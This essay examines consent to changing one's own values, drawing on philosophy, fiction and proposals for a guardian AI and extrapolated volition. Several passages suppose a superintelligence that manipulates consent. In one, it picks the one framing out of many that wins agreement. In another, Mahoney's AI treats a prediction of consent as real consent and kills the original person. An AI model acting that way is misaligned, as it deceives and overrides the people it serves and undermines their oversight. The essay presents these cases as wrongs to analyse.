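Akon warns the Lady 3rd that he cannot speak for all humankind. She replies that his decision strongly indicates what other human decision-makers would decide. She may be right, but correctly predicting that people would agree is not the same as having their consent. A surgeon who correctly predicts that most people would donate a kidney to a dying brother still has no right to take one from a man who refuses.

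Her best justification is the defence of others, because human children feel pain they never agreed to. But a scraped knee is much less bad than being eaten alive, and humans who wanted to spare their children pain could do so without anyone altering the adults.

The same justification is much stronger against the Babyeaters, whose victims die in agony. The humans discuss one plan to sterilise the adults and raise the children not to eat their own young. They would imprison any adults who resisted, or kill most of them if prisons cost too much. The Superhappies' plan to delay the children's consciousness is kinder. Anyone who holds that a person has a right to govern their own mind has to explain why killing a Babyeater would be better than changing it, and the rights argument alone does not explain this.

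#### Survival

The pilot says the Superhappies want to turn humans into "something inhuman". Akon thinks they would become somewhat less than human but would still have art, stories and love. By Parfit's measure, people would survive the loss of pain if they woke up with their memories, friendships and plans. One reader reasonably commented that it is difficult to alter a single human characteristic without changing the whole person. A mother who can no longer feel embarrassment might apologise less, and nobody knows what would happen to her love for a child if it could never hurt her.

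The story has two endings. In one, as *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending* summarises it, humanity accepts the bargain. In the other, the officer responsible for the crew's sanity stuns Akon, and the ship returns to the human colony at Huygens to blow up its star. This closes the aliens' route to the rest of humanity and kills fifteen billion people. The sacrifice might be justified if the alteration amounted to death for every human being, but it is much harder to defend if the altered people would have lived on without pain.

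#### Error

The Superhappies know far more science than the humans, but they might still be wrong about what pain and embarrassment are worth. Their willingness to change themselves is attractive because it treats nobody's values as beyond question. But a fair compromise is no more likely to be correct than the positions it combines. If one side is right and the other wrong, compromising moves the side that is right towards a mistake. Another reader asked what would happen if the Superhappies kept meeting species that all changed them in the same direction. They could make a fair bargain every time and still end up with values they would once have found appalling. Once the three species agreed with each other, nobody outside the agreement would be left to point this out.

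#### Power

Akon may be right to trust the Superhappies to be fair, but he has nothing else to rely on, like the slave of Pettit's kind master. When their negotiations with the Babyeaters fail, the Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship without warning. They apologise to Akon and explain, perhaps truthfully, that children would die if they delayed. The attack shows how little protection a weaker party has if it refuses an agreement.

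A third reader proposed changing the bargain so that humans' capacity for pain would be switched off by default, and each person could choose to switch it back on. No child would then suffer without choosing to, so the Superhappies would get most of what they wanted. Adults who valued their pain could keep it, as long as the Superhappies didn't tamper with the switch or with people's wish to use it.

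## Consenting to a change in one's own values

A switch that each person controls would respect the rule that nobody may alter people against their will. But the rule needs an account of when people have really agreed, and Bostrom and Lorrey did not give one. Medicine has a well-developed one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's consent is valid if she has enough information, is competent to decide and agrees voluntarily. She can also withdraw it, however many times she has agreed before.

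These conditions work well for knee surgery. The patient wakes up caring about the same things as before, so she can compare the result with what the surgeon promised. After an operation on her values, she would judge the result by the values the operation gave her.

### Information

In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone who has one chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it, and they love it. They tell her that life now has a new purpose, but that a human cannot understand what being a vampire is like. She therefore can't compare the two lives by imagining what it would be like to live each one. Paul considers it "awfully suspect" to rely on what the friends say, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

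Becoming a vampire teaches a person something she could learn only from experience, and it changes what she cares about. These two changes can happen separately. A person who tastes durian, a pungent Asian fruit, for the first time learns something that no description could have taught her, but she goes on caring about the same things. Paul thinks that some real choices bring both changes, such as having a first child or getting a cochlear implant after a lifetime in the Deaf community.

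Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a reply by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, who imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. They conclude that it is reasonable to look. McKinnon argues that a person whose present life is bad enough can rationally choose a change without knowing what it will be like, and gives the example of trans people at risk of suicide before they transition.

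Both replies are convincing when people's standards stay the same. People who look into the box presumably mean the same thing by "good" before and after looking. The vampires may not, so a human can learn less from their enthusiasm.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes that people facing such choices give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose, to simplify, that a woman can take a drug that would make her love her office job and lose interest in painting. She scores her present life at 8 and would go on doing so without the drug. She scores the life the drug would give her at 3, but once she had taken it she would score that life at 9. If she gives her present values a weight of w and her later values the rest, the drugged life is worth:

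3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

This is more than 8 only if w is less than a sixth, so she should refuse unless she cares very little about her present values. But whoever designs the drug could change the answer by making her later self more enthusiastic. If she would score the drugged life at 100, then by the same method she should take the drug unless her present values get at least about 95% of the weight. The method also assumes that a score means the same thing before and after the change, which Paul questions. It may help a couple deciding whether to have a child, since nobody has designed parenthood to produce high scores, but it gives little protection against someone who designs a drug to produce them.

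Paul advises choosing based on whether one wants to discover who one will become. This makes sense for someone curious about parenthood, but curiosity would be as good a reason to become crueller as to become kinder.

#### Explaining a vaccine to a dog

In December 2009, Thomas Buckner asked SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, whether builders should force an AI to tell humans the truth and volunteer anything it considered relevant. Mahoney (2009), in *A Thought Experiment*, replied with an analogy in which your dog has created you and added code to your brain that makes you completely honest with it. The dog needs a rabies vaccination but does not want one. You cannot go against its wishes, so you have to explain what rabies is and how a vaccine prevents it, which you can do only by making the dog as intelligent as you are.

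The enhanced dog would probably agree to the vaccination. But its owner would have had to enhance it without its consent, because the dog could not have understood that proposal either, and enhancing a dog changes it far more than vaccinating it does.

Mahoney took the analogy further. An AI might consider the human fear of death irrational but be able to explain why only to someone as intelligent as itself. If it already had a model of your brain and all your memories, it could regard itself as the enhanced version of you, and the only step left would be to kill you. Such an AI would be wrong to treat its model as you, or its prediction that you would agree as your actual agreement.

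Even if the enhancement were harmless, the enhanced mind's opinion might not settle what the original would have wanted. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, a message in an earlier SL4 discussion, Wilson (2004) warned that extrapolating a person into something more intelligent might destroy something the person valued. The original could not recognise the loss, and the more intelligent version might not report it, just as a dog that had become a brilliant immunologist might no longer see the point of chasing balls.

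Mahoney's analogy makes understanding sound all or nothing, but patients can consent to a treatment without knowing what an immunologist knows. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the patient does not understand everything the doctor ought to disclose. Other philosophers accept consent from patients who know that they understand a treatment poorly and choose it anyway. Similarly, a woman might reasonably let a superintelligence change her values because she trusts it, even if she doesn't know what the change will be like.

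Everything then depends on whether she has good reason to trust it. Patients can trust surgeons partly because they can talk to people who have had the same operation, and because courts punish surgeons who lie. But people who have already accepted a change of values may, like Paul's vampires, approve of it only because their values changed, and a court might not be able to tell whether a superintelligence had lied. Informed consent may fail even among humans. *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (2023) concludes that the principle is "unequal to the task" when a treatment may transform the patient.

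Poor understanding undermines a refusal less than it undermines consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a competent man who refuses safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. The surgery would prevent a moderate disability and there is no time to correct him, but medical practice still forbids doctors to strap him down and operate. If people need to understand less to refuse than to consent, a superintelligence whose proposal is too complicated to explain does not have permission to go ahead.

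### Competence

A competent adult can understand her medical options, weigh them and choose. Her competence depends on these abilities, not on how she compares with her doctor, so she would remain competent if a superintelligence arrived, just as she does when a more brilliant surgeon joins the hospital. A superintelligence might claim the same authority over humans that owners have when they vaccinate their dogs without consent, but a dog cannot weigh a medical decision at all.

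But a superintelligence might be able to predict her answer to every possible way of asking. Prediction alone does no harm. A husband may know that his wife will order the fish, but she is still the one who orders it. Algorithms may one day reliably predict which patients will be glad to have had a treatment, but a hospital that used them would still have to ask patients for their consent.

The danger is that a predictor can phrase the question to get the answer it wants. For example, a superintelligence might simulate a woman's response to 1,000 accurate descriptions of a proposed change to her values and find that she refuses in 990 of the simulations. It then uses one of the other ten descriptions, and she agrees. Her reasoning is unimpaired, but her answer mostly reflects how the superintelligence chose to ask. Her agreement would be much better evidence of what she wants if she had agreed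 in 990 of the simulations.

Doctors face a small version of this problem. A patient comes away more hopeful if the doctor begins and ends a prognosis with the hopeful news, and bioethicists disagree about whether such mild manipulation invalidates consent. No order is perfectly neutral, so the test is whether the doctor chose it to help the patient understand or to make her agree. A patient who suspects the doctor is trying to make her agree can ask someone with no stake in her answer to explain the proposal again. This would also help someone dealing with a superintelligence, provided the superintelligence had not chosen who gives the second explanation.

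### Voluntariness

Most philosophers define coercion roughly as threatening to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she ought to be, unless she consents. A government that tells a dissident to accept a loyalty implant or go to prison is coercing him. Even if he is well informed and perfectly rational, his consent does not excuse what the government does to him.

Offers are harder to judge. Suppose a bank offers a stranger a well-paid job on condition that she accepts an implant that makes her unable to steal. If she refuses, she is no worse off than before. She might even welcome the implant as a way to prove that she is trustworthy, the same reason the mind-scan case was an exception to Bostrom's rule that people keep their fundamental values. But if every employer made the same demand, she could refuse only by giving up work.

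Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how competition might pressure people to change their values without anyone making a threat. He imagines a future economy that rewards only non-stop, repetitive work, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". People who enjoy humour, friendship, games and art for their own sake would be less productive than people who don't. Some might survive only by losing these inclinations or permanently suppressing them.

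In a companion scenario, uploads begin by paying specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then outsource language and even decisions about their personal lives. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, and competitors gradually replace them. The result might be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom argues only that nobody has good reason to be confident that evolution will avoid these two outcomes, and he predicts neither. Either could happen quickly, because a population of uploads might double in days, and those who expected to lose might give up what they valued before anyone forced them to.

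Competition can pressure people to consent to a change in their values. For example, ten architects each work 40 hours a week and love their weekends. One pays to have that love removed, works 60 hours and wins most of the commissions. The others follow one by one, until all ten share the commissions as they did at the start, but none of them has free weekends or wants them. Each architect was well informed and decided sensibly in the circumstances.

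A rich patient can clearly give valid consent to an unpleasant drug even if her only alternative is to die of her disease. This is a counterexample to the view, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a lack of good alternatives makes consent involuntary. Another proposal is that consent fails only if the offer itself unfairly takes options away. By that standard the architects' consent is valid, because the other architects' actions, not the clients' offers, reduced their options.

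Whoever edited the architects seems not to have wronged them. But their ten valid agreements produced a result that all ten would have voted against at the start, so consent shows at most that nobody wronged them individually. To prevent this kind of loss, they would need a rule that binds all of them. Bostrom suggests taxing the most efficient ways of living and subsidising the ones people value. He thinks this could work in the long run only under a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, because otherwise competition would resume between countries. He acknowledges that creating one might also increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime.

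### Approval after the change

People often defend a decision they made for someone else by predicting that she will be glad of it later. Parents say this about piano lessons, and they are sometimes right. But this defence fails for a change to someone's values if the change itself is what makes her glad of it.

Suppose that 30% of the changes people could make to their values are good, and that everyone who undergoes a change approves of it afterwards because the change includes that approval. Approval is then no evidence that a change is good, and the chance that an approved change is good is still 30%. Now suppose that approval is not built in, and follows 90% of good changes and 30% of bad ones. The table shows the results for 100 changes, using these purely illustrative numbers.

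| | Number approved if approval is built in | Number approved if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 30 good changes | 30 | 27 |
| 70 bad changes | 70 | 21 |
| Share of approved changes that are good | 30% | 56% |

In the second column, 27 of the 48 approved changes are good, or about 56%. Approval is then some evidence of a good change, but relying on it alone would still be reckless. To make someone 90% confident that a change was good, approval would have to be 21 times as common after good changes as after bad ones.

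Regret is more informative than approval. In the second column, people do not approve of 52 changes, and 49 of these (94%) are bad. A designer who builds approval into a change therefore removes the best evidence that something has gone wrong.

A similar difficulty affects a popular argument for nudges, such as enrolling workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges that help people choose what is best "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew objects that this test is inadequate when a nudge leads to an experience that transforms the person judging. Most pension nudges do not lead to such an experience, but an implant that changed its owner's values would.

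### Whose values are they?

Someone who has bought a new value might still wonder whether it is really hers. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether what makes them a person's own is how her mind is now or how it came to be that way.

Harry Frankfurt holds that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how their mind is now. Besides their desires, people have preferences about which of those desires should move them. Talbert (2009) explains this in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* with Frankfurt's example of a willing addict. The addict would take his drug whatever he thought about his craving, but he has made the craving his own because he is glad to have it, unlike an unwilling addict with the same craving.

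Critics of Frankfurt object that someone could implant a craving together with gladness at having it. Frankfurt accepts this, and insists that even a person whose mind others have thoroughly manipulated is responsible for what she does if she has the right attitude to the desires that move her. On his view, a loyalty implant that also made its bearer want to be loyal would leave her responsible for her loyal acts.

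John Christman originally focused on a desire's history instead. As Weimer (2009) summarises it in *Beyond History*, Christman's early theory counted a desire as autonomous if the person approved, or would have approved, of how it developed, and if this approval did not come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. A woman who carefully chooses an implant passes this test, while one who would have fought off the surgeon fails it if we go by her views before the operation.

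Mele replied that people can acquire a desire autonomously without keeping it autonomously. In his example, Alice, a specialist in addiction, freely makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and decides to stop, but she can't get rid of the craving. Mele concluded that people autonomously keep a desire only if they could shed it, or if they do not rationally judge that they should.

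Mele's condition explains what is wrong in Alice's case, but a drug could be designed to get around it. If the drug had also stopped Alice from ever seeing a good reason to quit, she would never judge that she should shed her craving, and the condition would not count against her. Christman later turned to a different test, based on whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected on it at length, knowing how she had acquired it. Weimer suspects that this test has the same weakness, because the person's reaction would depend on her present mind, which an editor can change.

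The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* adds that on such theories endorsement counts only if the person's circumstances leave her able to reflect. This condition rules out endorsement produced by crude brainwashing. But Weimer points out that a manipulator can leave his victim's ability to reflect intact. He can make the new value so central that she uses it to judge everything else and seldom thinks of questioning it.

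In an example of Mele's, a dean secretly makes Beth as industrious as Ann. In a darker version, manipulators turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injured someone, it would be reasonable to blame her, because she would really bear her victim ill will. This is plausible, and the manipulators could still have done Beth a terrible wrong.

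Suppose someone changes a woman's values without her consent. Asked the next morning whether she would like her old values back, she laughs at them. On Frankfurt's theory, it is hard to see why her answer should count for less than anyone else's. Mele can discount it because the change bypassed her control over her own mind and she cannot shed the new values. Mele's view is better here, because otherwise anyone could alter a person's values first and treat her approval the next day as consent.

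It does not follow that someone else may change Beth back against her will. If she is dangerous, defending others might justify it. If she is merely industrious, she endangers no one, and after twenty years she may have a career and a marriage that depend on what the dean did. Restoring her old values would then destroy much of what she now cares about, so the case for restoring them weakens with time, even though what the dean did remains just as wrong.

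### Binding a later self

Some people try to protect their values from their future selves. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that wealth and age will change his mind, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, he wants her to think "that I cease to exist".

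Years later he does beg her. If he is the same person, he seems as entitled to change his mind as a patient who withdraws consent. If he is a different person, it is unclear what gave the young man authority over him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem about people with dementia. If the illness has made someone a different person, holding her to her earlier wishes about medical care is like holding her to a stranger's.

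If this dilemma applied to every commitment, it would also rule out ordinary contracts and promises, which restrict what people can do after they change their minds. The nobleman's document affects only his land, so the older man is still free to despise socialism and argue against it. His wife can reasonably keep her promise about the land, but she could not reasonably have a surgeon restore his socialism while he protested. There is a similar distinction in medical ethics. Patients may ask their doctors to spare them the details of a treatment, especially if they can change their minds and ask for them later. But many people think that nobody can sign away the right not to be a slave, and the same may be true of the right to leave a clinical trial.

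Ulysses is the usual example of justified binding. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he listened to the Sirens, and he was glad of it afterwards. His case is easier than the nobleman's because the change was brief and he recovered from it without anyone altering him.

A woman might take on new values for a month and instruct her doctor to restore the old ones at the end, whatever she says by then. She will protest beforehand and thank the doctor afterwards, but the values she holds at each time guarantee her response, so neither response is good evidence of whether restoring the old values is right. The doctor has to rely on their earlier agreement, and on whether she still has the standing to cancel it when she protests. The case for restoring her old values is strongest if little else in her life has changed during the month.

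#### Copies

Uploading could make these conflicts much more common. Suppose an upload called Vera signs a contract that lets a company make nine copies of her and edit each one to love a different kind of work, while Vera receives their wages. Each copy wakes up remembering that she signed the contract, and for a moment she has exactly Vera's reasons for signing it.

If the company wakes the copies before editing them, it has to ask each one again for consent. A patient may withdraw consent she gave an hour ago, and a copy cannot have less right to do so than the woman whose memories she has. Vera's signature is good evidence of what the copies will say, but a copy might change her mind once she knows that she is one of those to be edited and not Vera, who keeps her values and gets paid.

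The company could avoid asking a copy for consent by editing the files before running them. No copy would then have Vera's original values and lose them, so Bostrom's argument about choosing among possible minds would apply. The company would still need Vera's permission, since it is using her memories and character to make someone new. But her permission could not justify making a mind that was unable to question its love of work, any more than a mother's permission could justify doing that to her child.

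Copies might also protect a person who modifies herself. In a note to his essay, Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which she gives trusted agents the power to reverse the changes if they believe she would not have approved of the changes beforehand. An upload could give this power to an unmodified copy of herself for a limited time.

The copy would be an excellent judge of what the original wanted, since she would still want it. But she would also share all of the original's blind spots. If a timid woman modified herself to be brave, her timid copy might be alarmed by the result and reverse it. If the modified woman objected, the copy would be in the same position as the nobleman's wife, but with power over another person's mind rather than over land.

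### Conditions for a defensible consent

Consent to a change of values will rarely be as secure as consent to knee surgery, but some arrangements would make it much more secure than simply agreeing once. A person could leave part of herself unaltered to judge the rest, wait before deciding, keep the ability to reverse the change, and take advice from someone with no stake in her decision. She should also be able to refuse without losing her livelihood.

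A change to someone's values can itself cause her to approve of the change. Leaving part of her mind unaltered addresses this problem. Someone who wants to be more patient could change only her temper and keep the values she would use to judge the result. Her approval would then be some evidence that the change was good. Keeping those values separate is harder when the change is deeper, and may be impossible when it alters a fundamental value, because she uses that value to judge everything else. The change could also have side effects on the values she meant to keep.

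The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended making transformative decisions gradually and keeping a way out, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Small steps let a person learn what a change is like before she goes further. But each step slightly alters the values by which she judges the next, so a long series of steps, each of which she approved at the time, could leave her with values she would have rejected at the start. A written record of her original reasons would help her notice this, but would not ensure that she cared about it.

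Delay protects people from acting on impulse or accepting a dazzling offer too quickly. A month's wait would give the woman who was about to give up painting time to finish a picture and find out how much she would miss it. The wait would do little to protect her from a superintelligence willing to spend the month persuading her. It also wouldn't help the architects, who would lose more commissions in the meantime.

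Greg Egan's story "Axiomatic" (1990) depicts a temporary change in values that has lasting effects. A man whose wife died in a robbery wants to kill the robber, but he believes too strongly in the sanctity of human life to do it. He buys an implant that will suppress this belief for three days. He knows what it does, nobody pressures him, and it wears off on schedule. By then he has killed the robber. He also misses the certainty that the implant gave him, and decides to make the change permanent.

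He meets every ordinary condition of consent, but his case shows two limits of reversibility. Restoring a person's values does not undo what he did without them, and the person harmed may never have agreed to anything. The trial also changed what he wanted, in addition to giving him the information that Paul says people lack before a transformation, so it may influence his decision even after the implant has worn off.

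Another of Egan's stories, "Reasons to Be Cheerful", gives its narrator continuing control over what he enjoys. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) uses the story to discuss Frankfurt's account of free will and manipulation. A brain tumour makes the narrator constantly happy when he is twelve, and the treatment that destroys it leaves him unable to feel pleasure for eighteen years. Surgeons then give him a prosthesis based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he enjoys almost everything. Later he gains the ability to adjust how much he enjoys each thing, and has to decide what sort of person to be.

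His agreement to the prosthesis is easy to defend. He could not know what it would be like, but as in McKinnon's example, his life without it was bad enough to make the risk reasonable. The controls also spare him Alice's predicament, because he can remove a preference he comes to regret. But he still has to decide which preferences to keep, and he could have set differently any preference he uses to make that decision. He could also change himself so that he never wanted to use the controls again.

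Independent advice would help a person understand a proposed change to her values and avoid being steered into accepting it. The best adviser would understand the proposal as well as the party making it, gain nothing from either answer, and not have undergone the change. If a superintelligence made the proposal, probably only another superintelligence would understand it well enough to advise her. If the two disagreed, she would have to decide which to believe, though both would be far more intelligent than she is. Even if they agreed, she could not easily tell whether they were both right or had both made the same mistake.

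Giving people a fair alternative to consenting would do the most to make their consent voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which researchers give poor patients a life-saving drug whether or not they join a risky trial, so that those who join do so for reasons other than getting the drug. Similarly, a society could guarantee an income to people who keep their love of weekends. It would have to fund this from what the others produce, even if the recipients became a tiny minority of voters.

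## Proposed safeguards: a guardian AI, extrapolated volition and rights over one's own mind

Guaranteeing an income to people who refuse a change in their values would require someone to collect the money, pay it out and stop others from changing those people's values anyway. Human governments might be unable to do this once superintelligences exist. Proposed safeguards include a guardian AI that enforces each person's choices, an AI that acts on what people would want if they were wiser, and legal rights over one's own mind.

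| | Guardian AI | Extrapolated volition | Legal rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Each person, within limits that the guardian enforces | An AI, by working out what people would want under better conditions | Each person, within limits that legislatures and courts set |
| What counts as consent? | Explicit permission | Nobody has to consent; a prediction takes the place of asking | Informed and voluntary agreement |
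| What if a person's wishes conflict with their good? | The wishes normally prevail | The wishes of a wiser version of the person can prevail | The wishes prevail, with exceptions such as people who cannot decide for themselves |

### A guardian that enforces people's wishes

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky's working model was an AI that respects each person's wishes about their own life. It does not cause pain, death or alteration without the person's consent, and it tries to intervene when it sees this happening. It also tries to do what people ask. This lets each individual decide what is good. Nobody should be able to interfere with a person's choice to live, or probably with a choice to die. Yudkowsky was not certain that only wishes mattered, so he also wanted the AI to understand every other consideration that people bring to moral questions.

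The most ambitious version of a guardian AI is the "Sysop", a superintelligence that acts as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. On an ordinary computer, one program cannot write into another program's memory, because the operating system does not carry out the instruction. Similarly, any attempt to kill, harm or alter another person without that person's explicit permission would fail, as attempts to break the laws of physics do. A man who disliked interference might not notice the Sysop until he tried to turn some of his property into a laser aimed at his neighbour's house.

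The Sysop would grant most requests, including one to become superintelligent. It would refuse to kill a third party, to give anyone more than their share of the solar system, or to upload and upgrade someone against their will. Under this rule, the Superhappies of Yudkowsky's story could not have removed humanity's capacity for pain without asking each human.

Yudkowsky suggested that each of the six billion people then alive could either upload and receive a six-billionth of the solar system or stay on Earth. Anyone who created a new mind would have to give it enough computing power to live on. These shares would make consent much more voluntary. For example, the ten architects could all have kept their love of weekends, because with that much wealth they would not have needed to win commissions.

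He wanted a single guardian because of two problems he saw in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where uploads live in many communities called polises, each with its own rules. If every new AI founded its own polis, one of them would sooner or later be an aggressor. If each had a 1% chance of being one, the chance of at least one aggressor would be about 63% among 100 polises and 95% among 300. Perfect defences would stop an aggressor from conquering other polises, but they would also stop outsiders from intervening if a cruel ruler created and tortured trillions of victims inside his own. A Sysop underneath all the polises could prevent both the conquest and the torture.

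But a Sysop would also hold power that nobody could take back. Yudkowsky answered that people fear power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and an AI need not have that tendency. He also distinguished physical power from a dictator's social power, since an AI could have the power to do anything and still choose not to meddle. This reasonably answers the fear of a corrupt guardian, but an honest guardian could still be mistaken, for example about which beings count as persons. People would have no appeal against its mistakes, and even if it made none, they would be in the position of the slave with a kind master. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to decide whether to have a Sysop. He expected a friendly AI to choose the arrangement for itself, and to reject it if no single entity could be trusted with so much power.

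#### What the guardian would count as permission

Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Egan's *Diaspora* that had shaped his thinking. Once a new citizen of a polis becomes self-aware, nobody can intervene in its mind without its consent. A citizen who goes insane may therefore spend tens of thousands of subjective years in confusion and pain, with a mind too damaged to authorise help. The narrator calls this the price of autonomy. Yudkowsky asked in brackets how the polis defines self-awareness and consent. He also asked, did the citizens not see the insanity coming, and could they not have authorised help in advance?

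He regarded these as matters of "fine detail", but the protection depends on them. Suppose a citizen signs an instruction to cure him if he goes mad, and then, when mad, screams at the guardian to stay away. If only present permission counts, he suffers for millennia. If the earlier instruction counts, the guardian has to judge whether he is mad or has simply changed his mind, which is the judgement that made the Russian nobleman's case so hard. Even a guardian that only enforced people's decisions would therefore have to judge which of their statements to treat as decisions.

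#### Whether it may persuade, warn or refuse

Suppose a father asks the guardian to remove his love for his children because it makes him anxious. The change would affect only his own mind, so the 2001 model seems to require the guardian to grant it. Refusing would mean overruling him about his own values, but complying without comment might help him make a terrible mistake that the guardian could have pointed out.

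Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, found that warning someone before granting a harmful wish is inadequate in at least one case. Fred, a hunter-gatherer, makes a wish that will kill him. The genie tries to explain the danger, but Fred angrily tells it to stop talking back and obey, so the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between this and shooting Fred.

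This is consistent with letting people choose death, because Fred wants something else and does not believe that it will kill him. The guardian could draw the same distinction for the father. If he does not believe that the change will make him indifferent to his children, the guardian has a reason to hold back until he understands this. A guardian that respects his wishes has no such reason if he understands the effect and still wants the change, though it could make him wait, keep a copy of his old values and protect his children's interests.

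Persuasion is harder to regulate, because people choose to listen. A rule against altering minds without permission would forbid implanting an electrode but might not forbid an irresistible speech. Yudkowsky thought that AIs of roughly human ability would improve politics as fair and truthful voices, and would tend to make society more altruistic. A guardian far more capable than its listeners could not safely have the same freedom to speak, since it could probably get the father to accept or reject a change by choosing which accurate description to give him. It could explain the change in the way that best helped him understand it, and let him consult another adviser, but only the guardian could check that it had explained the change that way.

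#### Hibbard's objection

Much also depends on who builds the guardian. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that Yudkowsky's plan left out politics. Yudkowsky worked at SIAI, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be completely unworkable, and had relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers.

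Hibbard replied that researchers would not choose the values of the most powerful AIs. Individuals might have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations would buy them or governments would seize them, as he said governments had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. The dangerous AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000, and their owners would design them to pursue corporate profit or political and military power. Yudkowsky's guidelines also left words such as "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions, so an organisation could define them to suit itself. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to win regulation, and an agency to monitor AI development, much as governments regulate cars and household chemicals.

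Yudkowsky answered the next day that "There is nothing to fight over." He thought that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. In his view, anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that represented all of humanity. Anyone who tried to give it something as "small and mean" as a company's profits would lack the understanding to succeed, and would probably kill everyone, themselves included. He also rejected several assumptions he attributed to Hibbard, including that AIs would improve gradually and at similar rates, and that officials could inspect an AI's design and tell whether it was safe. He conceded that the issue might be "ordinary politics" if officials could understand the choices involved and the public disagreed about them.

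In his answer, Yudkowsky confuses being able to install fair values with wanting to. A government that knew how to make an AI respect everyone would also know how to make it loyal to the government, as he assumes in his own example of the loyalty implant. Hibbard was right that companies with enormously expensive computers would build the most capable AIs, and Yudkowsky was right that inspection would be difficult, because nobody can yet read a trained model's values from the numbers inside it. That difficulty makes regulation harder but does not remove the conflict of interest that regulation is meant to control.

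Hibbard also accused the institute of contempt for democracy and compared it to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. The comparison is harsh, but Yudkowsky had made a similar argument against regulators. He wrote that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends not to work well as a social process. His argument also applies to a small group that builds a guardian AI for everybody.

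### What people would want if they were wiser

A guardian that follows explicit wishes cannot help people who wish for the wrong thing by mistake. One remedy is to ask what they would wish for without the mistake. Philosophers had already used this idea to explain what it is for something to be valuable.

Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, gives the philosopher David Lewis's theory as an example of a dispositional theory, which bases a person's values on how they are disposed to respond under ideal conditions. Lewis held that your values are exactly those things that you would want to want if you had perfect acquaintance with them and thought about them with complete clarity. A woman who has never heard music may have no wish to hear any, but music is still a value for her if she would want to want it once she knew it well.

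Bostrom uses Lewis's theory to answer the worry that seeking posthuman values means betraying human ones. If a theory of this kind is right, some ways of living may already be values for us even though our brains cannot yet appreciate them. He wants the technology to be available to those who wish to use it, but he does not conclude that anyone should push people into those ways of living. He recommends exploring in careful steps, because people may not know which parts of themselves they are willing to give up until they understand the alternatives.

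#### Yudkowsky's proposal

Yudkowsky turned a similar idea into a plan for what a superintelligence should do. Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, and his "volition" is to have box B. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should work out the extrapolated volition of all humankind and act where people's volitions agree. It would do so by estimating what people would want under several conditions:

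1. If they knew more. Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

2. If they thought faster. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler method after another week's thought.

3. If they were more the people they wished they were. Fred wants to murder Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous. The AI finds that his real motive is hatred, that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this better Fred would be horrified by the murder. It therefore leaves the murder out of his volition.

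4. If they had grown up farther together. People influence one another, so the AI must not model each person as if they had spent their life alone in a padded cell.

5. Where their wishes converge and cohere. The AI does not simply count heads, and a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak, confused one held by 60%. Where the future depends on decisions that people have not made yet, the AI leaves their options open.

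6. As they would wish the AI to extrapolate and interpret their wishes. People's own wishes help determine which of their desires count, and the process can rewrite or replace itself if that is what they would want.

He also described three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. "Spread" means that the AI cannot predict what someone would want. "Muddle" means that a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The person would readily accept a short-distance result, need long education to accept a medium-distance one, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

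The AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves will place great value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

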